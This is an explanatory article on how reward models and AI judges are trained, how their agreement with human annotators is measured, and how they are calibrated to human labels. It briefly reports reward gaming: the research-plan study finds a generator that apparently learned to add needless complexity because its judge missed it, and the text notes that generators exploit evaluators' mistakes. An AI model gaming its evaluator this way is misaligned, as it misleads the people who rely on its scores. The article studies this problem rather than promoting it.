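# Aligning reward models and AI judges with human annotators

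## Reward models, judges and how agreement with people is measured

Reward models and AI judges, both called *evaluators*, are models that score or compare the outputs of other AI systems in place of a person. Developers need them because language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text far faster and more cheaply than people can grade it. The model that writes the responses is the *generator*, and the people whose ratings or choices train or check an evaluator are its *annotators*.

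A reward model is trained on a large collection of human comparisons to give a response a single score. A judge is a language model prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two. The two categories overlap. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes "discriminative" reward models, which output the score directly, from "generative" ones, which write their assessment as text, and a generative reward model is more or less a judge with extra training.

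Reward models and judges can both supply the signal that trains a generator, and both can compare finished systems, for instance when a company has to choose between two chatbots. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework for simulating training from human feedback, replaced the human feedback with a judge's verdicts, as *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts. On 30 July 2026, Arena, which runs public leaderboards based on users' votes between anonymous chatbots, introduced provisional scores for new systems that come from a reward model. A quirk in an evaluator can put the wrong system on top in a comparison, but in training it shapes the generator itself, because training rewards whatever the evaluator overrates.

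### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The basic data are preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is better.

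Getting from choices to scores takes a statistical assumption, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that an annotator picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Say the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

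Training compares these predictions with the labels. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The correction to the two scores is nearly three times as strong if the choice was B. Over many thousands of pairs, these corrections push the scores toward values that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

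The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would predict the same 73%, and Zhao shows that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. So a score of 1.2 does not mean that a response is good, and the comparison data do not determine how scores on different prompts relate to each other. The usual test is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs kept out of training in which the response the annotator chose gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, also has reward models score each response separately and counts the higher-scoring response as the model's choice.

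The recipe became standard with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Shuffling the pairs into one pool made the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. The basic design has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started with a 72-billion-parameter language model, added a layer that outputs one number, and minimized the same loss, again for one pass through the data.

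The Bradley–Terry model of human choice is convenient but rather crude. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some of its limitations: it doesn't allow ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it reduces helpfulness, safety and everything else to a single number. The problem with ties can be fixed fairly directly. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the standard loss often puts a sizeable gap between responses that people considered equal, and it uses a version of the model that assigns ties their own probability.

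Once the reward model is trained, the generator writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how much the generator can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### What a judge reads and returns

An AI judge needs only a prompt, not a scoring formula. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the method by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes the prompt as containing the material to assess, the criteria to apply and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation and sometimes with advice on how to improve the response. It may assess one response at a time, two side by side, or a whole list.

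These formats do not always give the same answer. Li and colleagues note that a judge can score one response 5 and another 4, then fail to choose the first when comparing the two. A judge comparing pairs can also pick A over B, B over C and C over A. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot produce such a cycle, because its scores can always be ranked.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, the voting site that Arena runs. In each battle, a user had put one request to two anonymous systems and voted for a response. The judges saw the request and both responses without the systems' names, wrote a brief justification, and then chose A, B or tie. Because judges tend to favor a response for its position, every judge read every battle twice, with the order of the responses swapped. A system won only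 if the judge preferred its response in both orders; anything else counted as a tie. The verdict changed with the order in 11% to 22% of battles, depending on the judge.

### How people's labels become one label

Annotators, like judges, can choose between two responses, rank several, or rate one on a scale, commonly from 1 to 5. The InstructGPT annotators rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gave harmful advice. For pairwise choices, the designers must decide whether to allow ties. Forcing a choice produces cleaner data, though some choices will be nearly random.

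Even selected and trained annotators disagree. The annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data had passed a screening test and had detailed written instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, because annotators work under time pressure and within a culture, reasonable annotators may differ, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

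Careful projects collect several labels per item and then merge them, most often into the *majority label*, the one that most annotators gave. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) instead averages the scores of three annotators. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counts an error as present only if two experts flagged it independently, so a judge that flags everything either expert flagged will appear to flag too many errors. Majority labels discard the label distribution (the share of annotators behind each label), so a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split both become "A". Much preference data has only one label per item, so there is nothing to merge. Each Chatbot Arena battle, for example, has a single vote from the user who asked the question.

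### Agreement on single items

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two raters, human or machine, give the same label. It is easy to misread because it depends heavily on which labels the raters can choose from. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with those of human experts and found 66% agreement with ties included and 85% without them. Random answers would have matched 33% of the time with ties and 50% without.

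*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each label, and asks how much of the remaining distance they covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance. The correction for chance can be drastic. For example, two raters might label 100 responses "fine" or "harmful" and agree on 80 of them.

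| | Both use each label half the time | Both use "fine" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | about −0.1 |

The number in the right-hand column is negative because the two raters never called the same response harmful. Each called 10 responses harmful, and they disagreed on 20 in all. The 80% figure is therefore useless to anyone who wants the evaluator to catch harmful responses.

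Researchers often translate kappa into words. On the conventional scale, which *NormasTCU* (2026) uses for judges of search results, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", and higher values are "substantial". Comparing the judge with people on the same items is more informative than these conventional labels. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI systems, six annotators and an AI judge decided whether responses broke a given rule. The judge matched the annotators on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the annotators matched one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). Readers who saw only the judge's kappa could have blamed the judge for a shortfall that comes mostly from disagreement among the annotators, which limits how closely any evaluator can match them.

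Kappa compares two raters at a time. For larger groups, there are related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which *Tiny Moves* uses. For numerical ratings, many studies instead report a correlation, which can also make a judge look better than it is. *Judge's Verdict* points out that a judge can correlate perfectly with people while being consistently too harsh. If it scores every response exactly one point below the annotators, the correlation is 1 and the raw agreement is zero. Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. A constant offset doesn't change a ranking, but a judge can track human grades closely and still differ from people on pass/fail decisions, so *BenGER* (2026), which tests AI systems on German law, also computes kappa on those decisions.

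### Agreement on the ranking of systems

Someone choosing between chatbots may not care about individual verdicts as long as the better system ranks higher overall. The usual measure is then a *rank correlation* between the evaluator's ranking of the systems and people's ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so two pairs in opposite orders give a tau of (34 − 2) / 36, or 0.89. Spearman's rho, a common alternative, is based on the distance between each system's positions in the two rankings.

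A judge can agree with people on most items but rank systems differently, or agree on fewer items and rank them the same way. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60 of 100 battles. One judge copies the human vote in a random half of the battles and flips a coin in the rest. It agrees with people about 75% of the time (kappa about 0.5) and gives X about 55 wins, so X still leads. A second judge copies the human vote everywhere except in 15 of X's wins, where something about X's formatting leads it to choose Y. This judge agrees with people 85% of the time (kappa about 0.7) but puts Y ahead, 55 to 45. The rankings differ because mistakes that favor one system add up, while random mistakes tend to cancel out over many items.

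AI judges' mistakes can consistently favor one kind of system. In an experiment on search engines, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that the judges ranked every system based on a language model above a set of "oracle" systems, whereas humans ranked the oracle systems higher.

Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement on the same 4,000 battles, which involved nine systems:

| Judge | Kappa with the human votes | Tau with the human ranking |
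|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A judge with a kappa of 0.27, which counts as "fair" agreement, ranked the systems almost as people did, so weak agreement on individual items does not necessarily ruin the ranking. A close match in ranking is not guaranteed, though. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim registered the hypothesis that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. The kappas probably understate the judges' quality, because the study kept only battles in which the user picked a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a miss, and because a single user's vote is noisy. The taus are also imprecise, since they are based on only nine systems.

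Arena reports a much better result for its own reward model, which it trained on millions of votes. It found a ranking correlation above 0.98 with live human scores for models released after the training data ended. Arena made this measurement itself, and the correlation may be high partly because the systems' scores are far apart. The reward model picks the better of two systems over 90% of the time when their scores differ by more than 10 points. When the scores are within 5 points, Arena says, human votes cannot separate the systems either.

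All these measures treat human labels as the standard, but researchers disagree about whether they should. Some think an evaluator should match people's judgments, while others think it should be correct even where the annotators are wrong. Some want it to reproduce the full range of human opinion, including minority views. Others would set agreement aside and judge an evaluator by whether it trains better generators and picks better systems.

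## The case for agreement with people as the goal

People's judgments are the obvious target for aligning an evaluator. On this view, a good evaluator gives the verdicts people would have given if they'd had time to read every response. An evaluator's *fidelity* is how well it does this.

### Why fidelity needs its own check

In the reinforcement-learning stage of the InstructGPT recipe, people influence the generator only through the reward model. If the reward model failed to learn something the annotators cared about, this stage can't teach it to the generator. An annotator's mistake affects one label among thousands, but an evaluator repeats its mistake on every response that triggers it, for every system it trains or ranks.

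In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) found that such mistakes do carry over. They took 155,577 votes by Arena users and had Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, pick a winner in the same battles. A reward model trained on a sample of 110,000 of Gemini's labels did worse on held-out comparisons than one trained on a sample of 45,000 human votes. Pooling the two sets beat the human votes alone only after Driss and colleagues weighted each example by how useful it was.

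In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) saw something similar happen to a generator. They trained a language model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge checked each plan against requirements taken from a published paper and against general guidelines, including one about avoiding needless cost and effort. On that guideline, the judge's scores rose during training while scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, fell. Machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training. They preferred the new plans 70% of the time but judged them more feasible only 36% of the time. The generator probably learned to add needless complexity because the judge was bad at spotting it. Still, the experts' overall preference for the new plans suggests that a judge can be useful without matching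 people on everything.

Another advantage of fidelity is that anyone can measure it directly against human labels, though collecting these can take a lot of work. Goel and colleagues needed 225 hours of experts' time to cover 100 research goals, with three experts per goal.

A more capable model is not reliably a more faithful judge, so developers can't skip this work by using their best generator as the judge. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and added its solution to the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

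Larger models don't always make better judges either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. Going from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised agreement with Arena votes from 62.5% to 68.8%. On PandaLM, another collection of human comparisons, agreement went from 77.9% to 76.9%. On graded answers to technical questions, it fell from 59.5% to 53.0%, though with only 200 examples that drop could be due to chance. In Han and Kim's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 matched Arena users less well than Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

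### The MT-Bench study

Much of the confidence in AI judges goes back to the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, from role play to coding. Each question has a follow-up, such as rewriting a travel post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. The study also used 3,000 votes from users of Chatbot Arena.

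Because different people had voted on the same MT-Bench answers, Zheng and colleagues could also calculate how often two people agreed:

| | First question, ties included | First question, ties excluded | Follow-up, ties included | Follow-up, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

In one study, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did. This gave developers a simple justification for using an AI judge, since replacing a human annotator with GPT-4 seemed to make the judgments no worse. Yang and colleagues list the study among those that established AI judges as practical evaluators.

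The 85% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because it covers only comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner. On the first question, that was 859 of 1,343, or 64%. Verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places counted as ties, so they were left out too. In the Arena results with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for Claude-v1, both weaker models. With ties included, the rates were 64% for GPT-4, 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude-v1. The weaker models came close to GPT-4 only when ties were excluded, because that removed about half of their comparisons.

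Some of the comparisons were also easy. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the chatbots were evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time for the most lopsided pairs. One of the six chatbots, LLaMA-13B, had no training in conversation.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledged biases in the judges and tested for several of them. For position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and GPT-3.5 46%. Claude-v1 was consistent only 24% of the time, mostly because it chose whichever answer came first. This test was hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either. For length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only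 9%. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but there was too little data to show whether judges favor their own answers.

Newer judges have smaller biases of the same kind. Yang and colleagues found that the recent model MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, when they swapped the order of the two responses.

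Another weakness of the comparison with human agreement is that the target is easy to reach when people disagree a lot. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, chose a task on which people hardly disagree. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and the judges only had to decide whether each answer was correct, using reference answers. Individual annotators matched the majority label 98.5% of the time. On Scott's pi, a close relative of Cohen's kappa, they scored 96 out of 100, and the best judge scored 8 points lower. The human figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own label counted toward the majority. Even so, the judges fell short of people on a much simpler task than the one they had become known for. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement gave a model a total score over 10 points away from the human one.

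### Values carried over from the base model

Training on human comparisons doesn't guarantee fidelity either. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, the *base model*, already trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of the base model in ten leading reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

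Researchers usually test a reward model on a sample of responses. Christian and colleagues instead had the model score every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which gave a complete ranking of the possible one-token answers. They used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and checked where words from psychologists' lists ranked. One list covers *agency* (individual goals and achievement), with words like "success" and "skills", and another covers *communion* (relationships with others), with words like "love" and "friends".

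On the positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The effect was medium-sized, but it extended to the top of the ranking, which matters most in training because the generator moves toward high-scoring responses. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

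The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the base models themselves gave to these words, before any training as reward models. To look at this more closely, Christian and colleagues compared two models as if one were a reward-trained version of the other. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities therefore recovers the reward, up to a scale and a constant. With Gemma as the old model (probability p) and Llama as the new one (probability q), they scored each token as

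score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor prevents tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the results. A token with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 60% in Llama scores 0.63, while one with probabilities of 0.01% and 0.06% has the same ratio but scores 0.0006. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

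The ten reward models had not all been trained on the same preference data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed at first, stabilized about a third of the way through training and never closed. On a second dataset, more data helped, but counteracting the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

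If two reward models learn from the same annotators in the same way but rank love and freedom differently, they can't both be faithful to what those annotators value. Presumably the preference data contain little about such questions, so the ranking comes from the base model. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this difference, since the models had similar results on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. But the experiments compare reward models with one another, not with the annotators, so they don't show which base model is closer to people. They also use one-word answers, which are very different from ordinary chat.

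### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Researchers can check a judge's consistency without human labels by giving it the same response several times, but a consistent judge isn't necessarily reliable. Tiwari (2026) tested this in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, using two judges small enough to run locally. Nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every response three times.

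| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average overrating, in points | 23 | 10 |

The nine people's scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so human disagreement can't explain the judges' poor results. The steadier judge agreed less with people. On math, its scores barely correlated with the human scores (0.03), compared with 0.51 for Qwen. The two judges also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either did with the human scores, so a second judge's approval is no substitute for asking people.

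These correlations probably don't carry over to a current judge grading a current chatbot. All the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and both judges are old and small. People also rarely agree this closely about open-ended text. But the distinction between consistency and fidelity doesn't depend on model size, because a judge of any size can make the same mistake consistently.

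### How closely current judges match people

Recent results vary a great deal with the task:

| Task | Evaluator | Agreement with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 155,577 Arena votes | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.1% | Driss and colleagues |
| Chat, 1,997 Arena votes | mimo-v2-pro, the best judge tested | 74.2% | Yang and colleagues |
| General instructions, PandaLM | Best judge tested | kappa 0.75 | Yang and colleagues |
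| Technical questions, 200 answers | Best judge tested | kappa 0.62 | Yang and colleagues |
| Machine-learning research plans | Majority of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet | kappa 0.30 | Goel and colleagues |

Gemini's 68.1% and the 87% that GPT-4 reached on Arena votes in 2023 measure different things. GPT-4 could call a tie, and the calculation excluded those cases, whereas Gemini had to pick a winner every time. The 2023 battles also included far weaker systems, such as Dolly-12B, which made some of the choices easy. If chance agreement is 50%, 68.1% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, or "fair" on the conventional scale. How much a judge could improve on this depends on how often Arena users would agree with one another, which can't be measured from a single vote per battle.

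The other datasets have several annotators per item, so the judges' agreement with people can be compared with people's agreement with each other. On PandaLM, the annotators' own kappa was 0.92, well above the best judge's 0.75. On the technical questions, the judge scored higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.56 for people. No judge came first on all the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, so a good result on chat is weak evidence about other kinds of task.

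Research plans are the hardest case. A kappa of 0.30 means that the three models' majority often differed from the experts' on individual plans, although Goel and colleagues still found a useful signal in the aggregate. The results also depended heavily on the choice of judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the plans written after training to those written before it 80% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-5-Thinking and 52% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The experts, who judged a smaller sample, preferred the newer plans 70% of the time. Someone relying on Claude alone would have concluded that the training made almost no difference.

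### Which people, and what if they are wrong?

Agreement with people is a clear goal only once someone has chosen which people. Arena's voters are whoever visits the site, and most of the MT-Bench annotators were graduate students. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on the full set of Arena votes and tested it on math, science and coding comparisons, labeled by qualified annotators or by checks of mathematical correctness. Its average loss was 0.663, compared with 0.693 for a model that called every pair 50–50, so training on the Arena votes had barely helped it predict these labels. The subject matter also differed, so the poor result isn't purely due to a difference between groups of people. But a reward model trained on one group's choices may be almost useless for predicting another's.

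People can also be wrong, or at least change their minds. When MT-Bench annotators disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. The annotators considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Perhaps GPT-4 had caught their mistakes, or perhaps they gave up sound judgments because its explanation was fluent. If the original votes were mistaken, an evaluator trained to match them would learn the mistakes too.

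A defender of fidelity can reply that the goal was always people's considered judgment, formed with enough time and knowledge. That is a more plausible target than a quick vote, but much more expensive to measure, and someone still has to decide whose judgment counts.

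## How evaluators are fitted to human labels

Once developers have decided whose judgments count, they can use a sample of those people's labels to correct an evaluator. Some methods only change the evaluator's final verdicts, while others retrain the whole model. The number of labels needed ranges from about a hundred to many thousands. Researchers usually measure the improvement on labeled items held out from the fitting.

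### Remapping the verdicts of a fixed judge

An AI judge can tell good responses from bad ones and still use the rating scale differently from people. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found that judges grading translations from 0 to 6 gave mostly high marks, while people used much more of the scale. They corrected for this by learning a function that converts the judge's labels to human ones, without changing the judge.

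They write each verdict as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen label. Stacking the judge's rows gives a matrix Z, and stacking the human rows gives a matrix Y. The method then looks for the matrix W that brings ZW as close as possible to Y:

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant (one millionth) that keeps the calculation stable. With λ this small, the formula amounts to a lookup table. Each row of W corresponds to one of the judge's labels and holds the share of each human label that went with it. The method replaces a new verdict with the most common human label in that verdict's row.

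Suppose that a generous judge and a person have both labeled the same 100 responses:

| Judge's label | Person: poor | Person: fair | Person: good | Person: excellent | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (50 responses) | 2 | 8 | 28 | 12 | Good |
| Good (40 responses) | 6 | 20 | 12 | 2 | Fair |
| Fair (10 responses) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Poor |

The original verdicts match the person's on 12 + 12 + 3 = 27 responses, and the remapped ones match on 28 + 20 + 6 = 54. But the remapped judge never assigns "excellent", which the person assigned 14 times. It also can't separate two responses that the judge originally gave the same label.

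Van den Burg and colleagues tried this on 29 tasks with three judges, using 100 labels per task, or a quarter of the data for smaller tasks. They report an average improvement of 142%, but this is relative to the starting accuracy, which was sometimes close to zero. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the median task gained only about 5 percentage points, and four tasks got slightly worse. Most of Sonnet's average improvement came from two tasks where its accuracy started at around 5%.

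One of those two was rating the fluency of summaries in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores. Claude's accuracy there rose from 4.5% to 79.7%. The other two judges also reached about 80%, so the remapping probably turned nearly every verdict into the label that people used most, which inflates raw agreement.

### Combining several scores

The correction has more information to use when the judge gives several scores. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma et al., 2026) has a judge rate a response on several qualities in a single call, then uses a small model trained on a small number of human labels to combine the ratings into one score. On MT-Bench comparisons, this raised F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 78% to 86%. On SummEval, the correlation with human scores was 0.74 when the small model used all the ratings and 0.60 when it used only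 one. A 9-billion-parameter open model with this correction reached 0.70, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1 without it.

The scores can also come from separate judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges, each instructed to grade one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They trained a small neural network on 80% of a set of 2,000 responses to predict an overall score from the ten grades. On the remaining 20%, the network explained 57.8% of the variation in the target scores, compared with 49.8% for the plain average of the judges and 35.3% for the best single judge. A linear rescaling reached 54.4%, so correcting the scale accounted for much of the network's advantage over the plain average.

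The target scores in that experiment came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to combine judges, but provides little evidence about agreement with real people.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues against dropping the less accurate judges when the goal is a reliable probability rather than just a winner. If judges make mistakes independently, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its votes count in reverse and are just as informative. Only a judge that is right exactly 50% of the time adds no information, and its weight is zero.

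Real judges share many of their mistakes, so Li also tested the idea on four benchmarks, fitting on half of each benchmark's labels (175 comparisons for the smallest and almost 1,500 for the largest). After fitting, the full panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks, though the difference was small in absolute terms. On RewardBench 2, with 174 reward models, the full panel gave the correct answer a typical probability of about 99.4%, compared with 98.7% for the top five. Dropping weak judges could still make the panel pick the correct winner more often, so someone who only needs a winner may prefer the smaller panel.

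### Showing the judge what annotators wrote

Human labels can also go into the judge's prompt. When van den Burg and colleagues tried the simplest version, with one labeled example for each possible label, average agreement rose by about 1% for two of their judges and fell by about 1% for the third.

Comments on the situation being judged seem more useful. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), Tamber, Puri and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations of 1,350 scenarios in which an AI assistant with access to someone's private data writes a message on their behalf. For each scenario, at least two annotators compared two possible messages, marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, and explained their choices.

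The researchers then carefully labeled 30 of the scenarios themselves and measured how well four judges matched these labels. The table shows the average kappa:

| What the judge read besides the scenario | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other message | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The middle row is closest to practical use, because a newly written message has no annotations yet. In the bottom row, the judge could partly copy the answer. The annotators' majority label had a kappa of 0.62 with the researchers' labels on leaks and 0.39 on omissions, so judges with annotations of the other message came fairly close to the annotators' level of agreement. These figures are rough because the test had only 60 messages.

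The annotations also made the judges agree more with one another. On new messages from 12 AI systems, their average kappa on leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of improvement, since judges reading the same comments would probably converge even if the comments were wrong.

The main limitation is that every scenario needs its own annotations. This is feasible for a fixed test set or a fixed set of training prompts, but a judge of open-ended chat will mostly face requests that nobody has annotated.

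### Tuning a soft prompt

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. *Soft prompt tuning* puts extra vectors in front of the prompt and adjusts them to maximize the probability the judge assigns to the human labels. These vectors do not correspond to any words, and the model itself stays the same.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) applied this to four open models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. It used 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots for training and 1,941 for testing. Three annotators had rated each reply from 1 to 5 on bias, toxicity and personalization. Each model learned to predict the rounded average of their ratings, using a separate set of 32 vectors for each quality.

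Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, rose in all 12 combinations of model and quality. The largest gains came from judges that had agreed very poorly with the human labels. The smallest Qwen model, which had given almost every reply a score of 1 or 2 before tuning, went from −0.76 to 0.75 on bias. Llama 3.1 8B had partly inverted the toxicity scale, and reversing its scores without any tuning would have raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39.

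Better instructions also fixed some of these problems. Given the annotators' full guidelines instead of short instructions, the same Llama model reached 0.64 on toxicity without any training. The tuned versions did better still, so the labels contributed something beyond the guidelines.

The tuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the annotators more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. This is useful for a company that wants a cheap judge for one narrow job, but the comparison favors the tuned model because the GPT models received only the short instructions. Janusko and colleagues also tried two starting points for the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test data, which makes the tuned judges look slightly better than they are.

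### Writing criteria from contrasting responses

Soft tuning produces unreadable prompts, so nobody can check what the judge has learned. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead turns preference pairs into explicit criteria. A large "teacher" model first describes each response separately, quoting the passages that support its remarks. It then condenses the differences between the preferred and rejected responses into a few criteria. A filter keeps the criteria only if a judge that applies them picks the preferred response. A smaller model then learns from the remaining examples to write criteria for new pairs.

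One test pair contained two summaries of a company's website. Without criteria, the judge chose the longer, heavily formatted summary even though it broke off mid-sentence. The generated criteria required a complete summary without unrequested headings or bullet points, and the judge then chose the shorter one.

Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the method, all with the same 8-billion-parameter judge. The judge's average accuracy on three collections of preference pairs was 76.4% without criteria, 79.0% with a criteria writer whose training examples came from a single step, and 85.8% with one trained on the contrasts. Training the judge as well, on another 3,000 examples, raised the average to 87.0%.

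The judge improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. The criteria writer improved little after 1,000 examples, averaging 85.6% at that point and 86.0% after 12,000. Liu and colleagues think explicit criteria make the judge's task much easier to learn. The plateau may also depend on the test collections and the teacher, so 3,000 is not a general estimate of how many labels an evaluator needs.

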